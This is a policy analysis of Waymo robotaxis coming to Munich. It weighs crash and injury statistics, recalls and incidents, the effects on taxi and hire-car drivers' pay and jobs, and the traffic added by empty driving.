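Even the independent studies depend partly on Waymo, which writes the crash descriptions and supplies the mileage, a figure American companies do not have to publish. Jang found evidence that such descriptions can mislead. Jang used a language model to determine from the points of contact in each report which vehicle had struck the other. The model correctly identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the driverless car was the striking vehicle, because the operators' accounts skewed its answers. This is a good reason to be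 cautious about claims of fault, but it affects the injury figures less, since companies must report injuries and airbag deployments in separate fields.

IIHS has called for better federal data for the same reason. Its president, David Harkey, said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the current reporting system could not track a large expansion. Researchers cannot keep reading every crash report by hand as fleets grow.

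#### The choice of human drivers

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones and people in old cars with few safety features. Waymo argues that these people are on the road, so the average driver is the right standard for measuring how robotaxis change safety. That is fair for a city deciding whether to welcome a fleet, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver in a new Mercedes needs a comparison with similar drivers in similar cars.

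Swiss Re made part of that comparison by counting only people driving recent cars. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Waymo says no public data allow an equally broad comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers. Roeder was therefore wrong to write that robotaxis are 12 to 20 times safer than "human-driven taxis". The figures he used appear to describe human drivers in general.

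The benchmark also cannot account for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. People crash more often late at night, so if Waymo's cars do an unusually large share of their driving then, the comparison understates their safety relative to human drivers.

#### Empty cars

About half of Waymo's police-reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS study involved a car with nobody inside. An empty car has no driver or passenger to injure, so fewer of its crashes count as injury crashes, however well it drives.

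Jang found that empty cars explained about 42% of the apparent difference in crash severity between driverless and human-driven cars. Someone was injured in 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven cars but only 28% of driverless-car crashes, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people inside, the injury share rose to 44% and the gap shrank to 21.8 points. The 42% applies only to how often somebody gets hurt once a crash has happened, not to Waymo's overall safety advantage.

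Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people in other vehicles and on the street, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, which is convincing evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole reduction. Empty cars also have little effect on the pedestrian and cyclist figures, since the person most at risk is outside the car. But the injury figures probably exaggerate how much safer a passenger is during a ride.

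#### Deaths

Human drivers would have had about 1,000 injury crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, which is enough to compare injury rates. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that this distance is tiny beside the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2023, according to The Verge (2026). The objection is weak for injuries, because the reliability of the comparison depends on the expected number of crashes, not on Waymo's share of all American driving.

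The group has a point about deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have had about one in the 50 million miles that Waymo drove. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. Over the 271 million miles to June 2026, the human rate would give about six, which is still too few for a precise estimate.

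Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to establish a separate rate for fatal crashes, and it does not publish one. Its three crashes with "serious injury or worse" may include deaths. Instead, the company cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make fewer deaths likely, but Waymo ran the simulations itself, and data from real streets would be stronger evidence.

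### Failures that crash rates can miss

A robotaxi can make a dangerous mistake without hitting anyone, and injury rates do not include such mistakes. Several of these mistakes have led to recalls in the United States, where a recall often means a software update, so the cars need not return to a workshop.

#### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus and then drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The fault affected software that Waymo had begun using only in August, so an update seems to have introduced it.

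In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses. Waymo updated the software by 17 November and said its cars now handled school buses better than people did, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made updates. By early December, the district knew of 20 incidents during the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

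The update did not end the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. Because the assistant's wrong answer overrode the software's decision to stop, Waymo needs to check its remote assistance as carefully as its driving.

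On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Chen (2026) raised the same question in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said it had finished installing the corrected software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing. The inquiry is a month old, and neither agency appears to have announced a final result.

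In Germany, drivers may pass a bus that has stopped with its hazard lights on, but only at walking pace. Waymo's cars would have to recognise the hazard lights and slow to that speed every time.

#### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Teoh and colleagues report that the NTSB opened an investigation. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion.

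The crash alone cannot show whether the car drove worse than a person would have. That depends on when the child became visible, how fast the car was going and how quickly it braked. Investigators should also ask whether a careful driver would already have slowed down because children were nearby, since a car that reacts faster than any human can still approach a school too quickly.

#### Closed roads and police signals

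In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said that three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and that another had tried to get past a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic.

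Waymo filed two more recalls within days, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). One concerns cars that enter closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that do not stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Another report put the number at 3,871.

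Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries and that the company was still developing a fix, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo had reportedly already released an update for police signals. California does not appear to have lifted the freeway ban.

These failures matter more for Munich than those involving school buses, because of the city's building sites and the hand-directed traffic around Oktoberfest. The freeway failures also fall outside Waymo's main safety comparison, which excludes freeways, so there is little statistical evidence about how safe a robotaxi would be on the motorway to Munich airport.

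#### The London police cordon

In spring 2026, a Waymo car drove into a police cordon in Harlesden, north-west London, where officers were investigating a double stabbing. The local Green Party said the cars did not meet minimum safety standards and started a petition asking the mayor, Sadiq Khan, to suspend Waymo's London trial, as PHTM reported in *London driverless taxi trial faces calls for immediate suspension over safety concerns* (2026).

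Waymo responded that a person was driving the car in manual mode. If so, the incident is not evidence about the software, but it does raise a question about how well Waymo trains and supervises its test drivers, some of whom are now driving in Munich. The petition does not appear to have stopped the London tests.

### What carries over to Munich

How Waymo's safety compares with that of human drivers depends on both Waymo's crash rate and the local drivers' rate. In the United States, the human rate varies much more between cities. Waymo had between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in each of its five areas, while the human benchmark ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. As a result, Waymo's injury crash rate was a tenth of the human rate in San Francisco but about a third of it in Los Angeles.

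If Munich's drivers are safer than American ones, Waymo's safety advantage will be smaller there even if its cars drive as well as they do now. In the March data, Waymo's cars had three serious crashes, compared with about 50 expected from human drivers over the same distance. If Munich's drivers crashed half as often as American drivers, they would have had about 25, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 16 times fewer crashes to 8 times fewer.

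The number of serious crashes avoided, which matters most to a city, would fall from 47 to 22, even though the percentage reduction would only fall from 94% to 88%. The reduction in all injury crashes would fall from 82% to 64%, and "6 times fewer" crashes with cyclists would become 3 times fewer.

Halving the human rate is a plausible assumption because Germany has roughly half as many road deaths per kilometre driven as the United States. That comparison includes motorways and country roads and covers deaths rather than injuries, so the difference on city streets could be larger or smaller.

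There does not seem to be a published injury crash rate per kilometre for Munich that matches Waymo's definitions, and national figures are only a rough substitute. German police record a little under 300,000 injury crashes a year over roughly 700 billion kilometres of driving, or about 0.4 per million kilometres. Waymo's American rate is also about 0.4 per million kilometres, which could mislead someone into concluding that robotaxis are no safer than German drivers.

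The German figure is too low to compare directly with Waymo's rate, because it counts each crash once, however many vehicles were involved, and leaves out unreported crashes. Applying the American corrections for both, 1.8 vehicles per crash and 32% unreported, raises it to about 1.1 per million kilometres, more than two and a half times Waymo's rate. Excluding motorways, where injury crashes are rarer per kilometre, would raise it further. These corrections may not suit Germany exactly, and the result is still not a rate for Munich. To calculate one, researchers would need the city's police records and the distance people drive on each type of street.

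Waymo's own crash rate could change too. Almost half of the injury crashes it avoided in the United States were collisions between vehicles at intersections. Many American intersections join wide, fast roads, where a mistake often injures someone. Munich's 30 km/h zones have fewer such crashes to prevent. Waymo's cars would also encounter cyclists much more often in Munich than they do in Phoenix. The data to June include almost no driving in snow by either Waymo or the human drivers in its benchmark.

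Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo starts operating later. Analysts have a similar reservation, according to Quartz (2026), because the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. This is less of a problem for Munich, since Waymo would map the city first and carry passengers only where it had approval. Waymo's steady crash rate across five quite different American areas is also a reason to expect a good result, although all five have American road rules and drivers.

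Extra driving could offset some of the safety benefit. Waymo says that it would have to increase total traffic by over 80% before crashes rose, which is misleading. With 82% fewer injury crashes per kilometre than human drivers, its cars would have to drive between five and six kilometres for every human-driven kilometre they replaced before injury crashes increased. If Munich's drivers crashed half as often as the human drivers in that comparison, the limit would be just under three kilometres. Rides that replace tram journeys add risk without removing any human driving.

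It will take time to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in Munich. In June, Waymo's fleet of nearly 4,000 cars was driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 1,600 kilometres per car. At that pace, 100 cars in Munich would cover a little over 8 million kilometres a year. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes at the American rate, or about 10 at half that rate, while Waymo would have three or four. A year might therefore be enough to see a difference in injury crashes. Measuring Waymo's effect on serious injuries in Munich would take many years, because human drivers covering the same distance would have only about one serious crash a year, or one every two years at half the American rate.

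A single crash could settle the matter politically long before then. Uber's self-driving programme lost public confidence after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise, once Waymo's main American competitor, stopped its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

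## What robotaxis would mean for taxi and ride-hailing drivers

Robotaxis would compete with Munich's taxi drivers and with the drivers of hire cars booked through Uber, Bolt and similar apps. The hire-car drivers probably have more to lose, because Waymo's service would be almost the same as theirs. A first fleet of about 100 cars would take only a few per cent of the city's rides, so heavy losses before 2030 are unlikely. But a robotaxi service needs far fewer workers than a taxi service, and most drivers who lost their jobs would not find new ones at robotaxi depots.

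### Taxis and hire cars in Munich

Munich has roughly 3,000 taxis and about 2,200 hire cars. In 2015 it had 250 more taxis and about 400 hire cars, according to the April 2026 council paper by Landeshauptstadt München. About 77% of the hire cars working in Munich in 2025 were based outside the city, up from 25% in 2022. City officials say hire-car companies move out to avoid Munich's strict inspections.

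Taxi orders are falling, especially for spontaneous trips, and the trade increasingly relies on regular contract work such as taking patients to appointments. That work is fairly safe from robotaxis because many patients need help getting to the door. Waymo could much more easily take app bookings by healthy adults, which are the core of the hire-car business.

Pay is low across the trade. Taxiverband Deutschland's *Geschäftsbericht 2025* estimates that German taxi, hire car and chauffeur services employ about 156,700 people in 23,800 firms, with total revenue of about €7 billion. That revenue comes to about €45,000 per worker, including part-timers, and has to cover cars, fuel and insurance as well as wages. Many drivers probably earn close to the statutory minimum wage of €13.90 an hour, or about €2,400 a month before tax for a 40-hour week.

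Some drivers earn less because their employers break the law. The city inspected 31 hire-car companies in 2023 and 2024 and found violations of labour or social security law at over 90% of them. The city may have picked some of these companies because it already suspected them, so the rate for the whole trade could be lower. But Munich's customs office (Hauptzollamt München), which enforces the minimum wage, wrote in *Einführung tarifbezogener Regelungen für den Mietwagenverkehr in München* that its taxi and hire-car cases had roughly tripled.

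Official figures on drivers' hours are unreliable. An expert from the consultancy Linne und Krause told the mayor in November 2025 that some companies delete shifts and invent breaks so that they can register people who work far more than full time as marginal part-timers.

### The quarrel over fares

A Munich taxi costs €5.90 plus €2.70 per kilometre, so a five-kilometre ride comes to about €19 without waiting time. Unlike taxis, hire cars do not have to charge this tariff, stay in service or accept passengers. On the city's test routes, hire-car rides were 18% to 35% cheaper than taxi rides, except on one short route where they cost 3% more.

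Uber said in April 2025 that a planned minimum fare would raise its Munich prices by an average of 45%. A price that must rise by 45% to reach a minimum is 31% below it, but the city took Uber's statement to mean that its prices were 45% below the minimum.

The consultancy's expert said hire-car trips cost up to 40% less than taxi trips, and that the platforms keep about 30% of the revenue. At that discount, a passenger pays €12 for a trip that would cost €20 by taxi, and the hire-car company receives €8.40. Two such trips an hour would just about cover a driver's minimum wage and the employer's social contributions, but leave nothing for the car. The expert said platforms subsidise their partner companies at first and reduce the support once the market is established.

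Munich introduced the minimum fare in July 2026, based on the taxi tariff. In October the city's administrative court ruled for five companies in urgent proceedings, and the city stopped enforcing the rule, according to onvista's *München setzt Mindestpreise für Uber und Co. aus* (2026). The court objected that the rule also covered trips into and out of the city, which are beyond Munich's jurisdiction. The main proceedings are still to come, so Munich might still save the minimum fare by limiting it to trips within the city. Stenzel reported in *Uber und Bolt in Köln* that a court had already stopped a similar rule in Cologne.

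The outcome matters to Waymo because a hire-car licence looks like its most practical option. The city's plan covered every hire-car trip booked less than an hour in advance and made no exception for driverless cars.

### Drivers' pay in American cities

The most detailed American data come from Gridwise, which makes an app that ride-hailing drivers use to track their earnings. Gridwise compares drivers in cities that have robotaxis to drivers nationwide. The Rideshare Guy, a publication for drivers, reported the changes in hourly pay below in *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* and *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*.

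| Area | July 2024 to July 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −1.7% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −3.7% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −0.4% |
| United States | +1.0% | +1.8% |

Drivers also made fewer trips per hour in the last quarter of 2025. The number was down 5.3% from a year earlier in five US cities with robotaxis, compared with 2.6% nationwide, according to Gridwise Analytics (2026). In Los Angeles, it fell by close to 10%.

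Hourly pay in Los Angeles did 5.5 percentage points worse than the national average in the later period. Waymo may have caused some of that, but the city also had severe wildfires in January 2025 and a slump in film production. Quartz reported that Waymo quadrupled its trips during 2025, yet pay in San Francisco and Phoenix fell more slowly in the later period than in the earlier one. If Waymo were the main cause, pay should have fallen faster.

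The newest figures look better for drivers in San Francisco, who earned 16% more per quarter in spring 2026 than two years before, according to Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. The median passenger price stayed at $16.95, but the platforms' median fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip. Across the five cities, average bonuses rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip. Uber and Lyft may be paying more to keep enough drivers on the road while they compete with Waymo. If so, robotaxis can raise pay for the drivers who stay.

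But average earnings per driver can also rise when occasional drivers quit and leave more trips to the others. Gridwise acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in each market.

In Los Angeles, the platforms' fee rate fell by only 3.3%, compared with 46% in San Francisco. Los Angeles drivers have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). A drivers' union in Atlanta also blames Waymo for lower pay, according to *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026).

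### Whether Waymo takes rides or creates them

*Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports estimates by the market research firm YipitData that robotaxis had 15% of booking value in both San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 16% in Phoenix. Their share therefore does not explain the difference between San Francisco and Los Angeles. A more likely reason is total demand, which San Francisco's AI boom has probably increased.

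According to official data, the number of people working for taxi and limousine firms in San Francisco grew by 7% in 2024, and their total pay rose by 14%, even though Waymo opened to everyone in the city that June. These figures probably leave out most Uber and Lyft drivers, who are self-employed.

YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) tracked individual passengers through their emailed receipts. It compared 268 Uber customers who had started using Waymo with 9,493 in the same cities who had not. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell at almost the same rate in both groups, while the Waymo users' total trips rose by 11%. If Waymo had mainly replaced Uber trips, its users should have cut back on Uber much more than the other customers.

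That is good news for drivers, but the sample is small and consists of unusually frequent riders. People who try Waymo may be those whose need for rides is growing anyway, and without Waymo they might have taken more Uber trips. Later customers may also behave differently from early ones. In spring 2026, a USC Schaeffer Center survey of 1,280 residents found that only a small minority in Los Angeles County used services like Waymo.

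Los Angeles is the more worrying comparison for Munich, where taxi orders are already falling. Robotaxis would also affect German drivers differently from American ones. Most American ride-hailing drivers are self-employed, so they lose income as soon as they get fewer rides. Hire-car drivers in Munich are usually employees of small companies that work for the platforms. Companies that follow the law bear the loss first and then cut shifts or close, while drivers at companies that don't may work the same hours for less pay.

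### Fares and waiting times

Waymo is still more expensive than its competitors in San Francisco. In early 2026, Obi, an app that compares ride prices, found that Waymo cost 12.7% more than Uber and 27.3% more than Lyft on average, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. In mid-2025 the difference had been 30% to 40%.

The price gap narrowed mostly because Waymo's competitors raised their prices. Since April 2025, Waymo's average price had fallen by 3.6%, while Uber's had risen by 12% and Lyft's by 7%, The Rideshare Guy reported. These changes imply that Waymo was 31% more expensive than Uber in April 2025. If Uber had kept its old prices, Waymo would still have cost about 26% more.

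Passengers in San Francisco waited an average of 5.7 minutes for a Waymo, 5.1 for a Lyft and 3.2 for an Uber. Waits for Tesla's small pilot service, which still had drivers on board, averaged 15.3 minutes, though its rides cost only $8.17. Waymo had more than 1,000 cars in San Francisco by then. With a tenth as many in Munich, it would have to serve a much smaller area to keep waits as short.

Without the minimum fare, robotaxis could undercut Munich's taxis even if they cost more than hire cars. Before the minimum fare, hire-car trips cost on average about 40% less than taxi rides, so a trip that cost €19 by taxi cost about €11.50 by hire car. Waymo charges 12.7% more than Uber in San Francisco. With the same markup over hire cars in Munich, the trip would cost about €13, almost a third less than by taxi. With the minimum fare in force, Waymo would have to charge nearly as much as a taxi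 and attract passengers in other ways.

Waymo may not want to charge low fares at first. Robotaxi rides still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in the United States and China, according to the International Energy Agency, cited in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). A driver can account for more than half of a taxi's costs, but a robotaxi has more expensive equipment and needs more maintenance and a control centre.

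### The jobs that replace driving

People still have to clean, charge and repair the cars, collect them when they break down and answer passengers' questions. Leah Kaplan, a researcher at George Washington University, describes this as splitting the driver's work into several new roles (GW Engineering, *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment*, 2025). Landymore (2026) reported in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* that some former Lyft drivers were cleaning and servicing Waymo's cars by August.

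Kaplan and two colleagues estimated how robotaxis would affect jobs in a 2024 study that Salvador summarises. They observed commercial services, read company and regulatory documents, and interviewed 27 experts. In their model, replacing taxis with robotaxis removed 57% to 76% of frontline jobs, and the remaining jobs were better paid on average.

Assuming an average of one and a half full-time drivers per Munich taxi, since some cars run two shifts, 100 taxis would employ 150 drivers. On the model's figures, 100 robotaxis replacing them would need 36 to 65 workers, a net loss of around 85 to 115 jobs. The loss would be greater if each robotaxi carried more passengers than the taxi it replaced.

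Not all of the remaining jobs would have to be in Munich. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. They worked in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. At that ratio, 100 cars in Munich would need two or three assistants at a time. Covering each post around the clock takes about five people, so about 12 of the jobs would be for remote assistants, leaving roughly 25 to 55 at the depot and on the street.

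German rules could raise these numbers. If the required daily check took 20 minutes per car, checking a fleet of 100 would take more than four eight-hour shifts a day. Waymo has not said where the remote staff for its Munich cars would work, but the rules for technical supervisors and the need to understand German road signs make an office in Germany more likely than one in Manila.

Most taxi drivers probably lack the technical qualification a supervisor needs, but experienced drivers might well qualify as supervisors' assistants after training. The city could ask Waymo to recruit assistants from the taxi trade.

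The test phase also creates jobs. Eight test cars running around the clock would need about 40 safety drivers, perhaps as many people as a fleet of 100 robotaxis would employ locally. Taxi drivers could work as safety drivers, as they do in Tokyo, but most of these jobs would end once the cars could drive without anyone at the wheel.

### Whether Germany lacks drivers

The number of hire cars in Munich has more than quintupled since 2015, and taxis get fewer orders. Supporters of self-driving vehicles often argue that few people would lose work because Germany is short of drivers. This is convincing for buses and trams, where operators cancel services because they cannot fill shifts, but it does not fit Munich's taxi and hire-car market.

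Berlin looks similar. Berlinboxx reported that the number of taxis there rose from 5,400 in December 2024 to over 6,600 at the end of January 2026, although demand had been falling for years. More taxis do not necessarily mean more drivers, since some taxis may stand unused, but companies would be unlikely to add 1,200 if they thought they could not find drivers.

Rides may still be scarce at times, such as on Saturday nights or during Oktoberfest. Robotaxis could help then without taking much work from drivers. But Waymo would also run its expensive cars on quiet Tuesday afternoons, when taxi drivers are already waiting for passengers.

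Some drivers could move to buses, but they would need a bus licence, several months of training and often better German. The Rideshare Guy cites S&P Global projections that robotaxis will not match human-driven ride-hailing in the United States until about 2040. On that timetable, a driver who is 60 now may retire before robotaxis become common, but one who is 35 has reason to worry.

### How much a small fleet would change

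Waymo provides more than 500,000 rides a week with about 4,500 cars, or roughly 16 rides per car per day. At that rate, a hundred cars in Munich would provide about 1,600 rides a day. If we assume that the city's 5,200 taxis and hire cars each provide ten rides a day, Waymo's rides would equal about 3% of theirs. Not all of Waymo's rides would replace taxi or hire-car rides, so the trade as a whole would lose very little business in the first year.

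Drivers in the centre might notice the competition sooner, because Waymo would probably open in a few busy districts, where its share of trips would be several times higher than across the whole city. Many hire-car companies also have such thin margins that losing a few good trips per shift could put them out of business.

On the same assumptions, Waymo would need about 500 cars to reach the 15% share that robotaxis have in San Francisco. The Münchner Taxi-Zentrum's letter of intent with Tensor also covers up to 500 cars, although those could go to several German cities. Waymo reached its San Francisco share about two years after opening to everyone there. If it opened in Munich in 2028 and grew as fast, drivers could face similar competition around 2030. German approvals and winter weather could delay that.

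### Equal rules for taxis and robotaxis

The taxi trade wants competitors to follow comparable rules on fares, service and fleet size. Its case is strongest on service, because taxi companies use profitable long trips to pay for the short ones they must accept. The city found that hire cars undercut taxis on the profitable routes, and robotaxis without a duty to carry passengers could do the same. A duty to serve everyone within the operating area, including wheelchair users, would make Waymo share the cost of unprofitable trips.

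A minimum fare is harder to justify for a driverless car. Munich's mayor defended it as protection against wage dumping and ruinous price competition, but a robotaxi has no driver whose wages could be pushed down. Protecting the taxi trade would still be a legal reason for the rule. But if Waymo's costs eventually fell below those of a taxi, a high minimum fare would raise both its profit per ride and the price passengers pay. The city might do better to impose a service duty and set the minimum only high enough to stop Waymo from selling rides at a loss to drive out taxis.

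Limiting the number of robotaxis would protect drivers most directly, but the evidence for it is indirect. *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to taxi drivers when Uber and similar services arrived in American cities. Drivers lost earnings in cities that did not limit the number of taxis, while losses were smaller or absent in more heavily regulated markets. But those limits applied to taxis, not to their new competitors, so the study does not show that limiting robotaxis would have the same effect.

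Enforcing city rules could also be difficult. An operator's place of business determines who licenses its hire cars, and Waymo's known depot is in Aschheim, outside the city. If the operator were based there, the surrounding district would issue the licence, and Munich would have the same enforcement problem it already has with most hire cars. Vienna puts taxis and hire cars under one licence, with a regulated fare that may vary by 20% for pre-booked rides. Munich's officials raised a similar idea with Uber, Bolt and FreeNow, but most of the platforms would not support it, and it would require a change in German federal law.

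## Whether robotaxis would add traffic or support public transport

If each Waymo car in Munich carries one party at a time, as in the United States, the service will probably add traffic. It could still help people who live far from a station or travel late at night. A first fleet of about 100 cars would add too little traffic for most people to notice. It would provide about 1,600 rides a day, while a traffic model of Munich described in *Effects of Dynamic and Stochastic Travel Times on the Operation of Mobility-on-Demand* (2023) contains 620,000 vehicle trips between 6 and 10 a.m. alone. Traffic would become a serious concern if Waymo and its competitors ran thousands of cars.

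### How a ride changes traffic

The effect on traffic depends on which trips the rides replace, how many people share a car, and how far the cars drive empty. Suppose robotaxis provide 100 rides of 5 km each and drive half a kilometre empty for every kilometre with a passenger. They drive 500 km with passengers and 250 km without, or 750 km in total. If 60 of the rides replace private car trips of the same length, this removes 300 km of car driving, and traffic grows by 450 km. Even if all 100 rides replaced such trips, traffic would grow by the 250 km driven empty.

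More generally, let *e* be the empty kilometres per occupied kilometre, *p* the average number of separate bookings sharing the car, and *r* the share of rides that replace private car trips. Each kilometre of ride then changes traffic by (1 + *e*)/*p* − *r* kilometres. Without sharing, *p* is 1, so each kilometre of ride adds at least *e* kilometres of traffic, because *r* cannot be more than 1.

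The formula leaves out two effects that could help Waymo's case. First, a robotaxi ride that replaces a taxi or Uber ride changes traffic very little, because it also removes that car's empty driving, though it takes work from drivers. Second, some households might give up their cars because they can rely on robotaxis when they need one, and then walk, cycle or take the train for most other trips. The driving they avoid could outweigh a lot of empty robotaxi driving, but nobody seems to have measured this effect for Waymo's passengers.

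### Empty kilometres in California

*Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyses Waymo's quarterly reports to California's regulator for August 2023 to December 2025, which cover almost 14 million trips and 86 million miles (139 million km). The cars had a passenger on board for 53.6% of that distance and drove the rest empty.

The cars carried passengers for only 36% of the distance they drove in the first month. This share rose as the service grew, then levelled off at 55% to 57% from mid-2025, so the cars were still driving 43% to 45% of their distance empty. Growth shortened the drive to each pickup, probably because more cars were spread across the city. But the distance they drove while repositioning or waiting for a booking showed no clear trend, so a larger fleet may not solve the problem of empty driving.

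If 44% of a car's distance is driven empty, it travels almost 0.8 km without a passenger for every kilometre with one. In the illustration above, the robotaxis would then drive about 890 km instead of 750, and traffic would grow by about 590 km. A new service in Munich could start with a share of empty driving closer to that of California's first month, when the same 100 rides would have required almost 1,400 km of driving.

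The depot could make this worse because it is in Aschheim, about 12 km from the centre of Munich. If 100 cars each made one return trip a day for charging and the legally required check, they would drive 2,400 km empty. Their 1,600 daily rides, at 5 km each, would total 8,000 km, so the depot trips would add 0.3 empty kilometres per occupied kilometre. A depot inside the city would avoid most of this empty driving.

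Earlier research that Abdelhalim cites put the empty share of ordinary ride-hailing at over 40%, so Waymo's cars seem to be about as inefficient as Uber's. The transport writer David Zipper told Streetsblog San Francisco (2026) that empty robotaxis "thicken traffic" and seem to undermine the companies' safety claims.

Zipper is right about traffic, but the safety argument depends on the city. If robotaxis drove empty as much as they do in California and 60% of rides replaced car trips, they would drive about three kilometres for each kilometre of human driving they removed. Based on Waymo's American crash figures, they would still reduce injury crashes. But the safety benefit would disappear if Munich's drivers crashed about half as often as American drivers.

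### What passengers would otherwise have done

No published survey seems to cover how Waymo's passengers would otherwise have travelled. The closest evidence comes from ride-hailing with human drivers. *Regulating Mobility-on-Demand Services* (Dandl, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2021) cites two American studies of ride-hailing's effects, one by Henao and Marshall and one by Erhardt and colleagues.

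Alejandro Henao drove for Uber and Lyft in Denver and asked about 300 passengers what they would have done without the service. About a third would have walked, cycled or taken public transport, and roughly one in eight would not have made the trip. Henao and Marshall estimated that ride-hailing, including the driving done without passengers, led to about 84% more driving than the same people would otherwise have caused. This was a small survey by one driver in one city, but it shows how a service can add traffic even when many of its passengers would otherwise have gone by car.

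Weekday delays in San Francisco grew by 62% between 2010 and 2016. Using a model, Erhardt and colleagues estimated that delays would have grown by only 22% without ride-hailing. San Francisco had thousands of ride-hailing cars on its streets at once, so a similar effect in Munich would require a much larger fleet than Waymo is likely to start with.

YipitData found that Uber customers who adopted Waymo increased their total trips by 11%, which seems less reassuring for traffic than for drivers' jobs. If Waymo's rides mostly come on top of Uber rides, they must be new trips or replace trips by private car, public transport, walking or cycling. Munich has more public transport passengers to lose than most American cities. In the data Dandl and colleagues used, public transport carried 45% of the people who travelled by car or public transport in the morning peak.

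Electric robotaxis would reduce exhaust fumes, but they would not necessarily save energy. If a robotaxi uses 25 kWh per 100 km and a petrol car uses 7 litres of petrol, which contain about 62 kWh, the robotaxi needs only 40% as much energy per kilometre. But in the original illustration, 750 km by robotaxi would replace 300 km by petrol car, and both would use about 187 kWh. If the robotaxis drove the same share of their distance empty as in California, they would use more energy than the petrol cars. As private cars become electric too, the robotaxis' advantage per kilometre will shrink.

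### Simulations for Munich

Several studies model driverless fleets in Munich, and some assume a favourable result from the start. *Effects of Dynamic and Stochastic Travel Times* takes all of its 13,000 passengers' trips from private car traffic. That is reasonable for its purpose, testing how a fleet copes with traffic jams, but it cannot show whether people would leave the train. Moia's *Unsere Forschung zu Ridepooling in den Städten* describes a Munich simulation in which a driverless fleet replaces car traffic. In Moia's *Autonomous Ridepooling Across Germany*, the company's consultants assigned 12 million daily trips to pooled vehicles. Moia sells such services, so it benefits from favourable results.

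In a simulation of the morning peak by Dandl and colleagues, travellers chose between a private car, public transport and a driverless service. To maximise its profit, the operator chose a fleet of 25,400 vehicles and a fare of €0.86 per kilometre, and 50% to 60% of travellers used the service. Even without new regulation, traffic density fell on the city's streets.

This result does not apply to a service like Waymo's. The simulation included only pooled services, in which strangers may share a car, and the vehicles carried 1.9 people on average. Less than 4% of their driving was empty because the simulation left out the repositioning of empty cars. The researchers also assumed that private cars carry only the driver, whereas German cars carry about 1.5 people on average. The model did not include walking or cycling, so nobody could switch from them.

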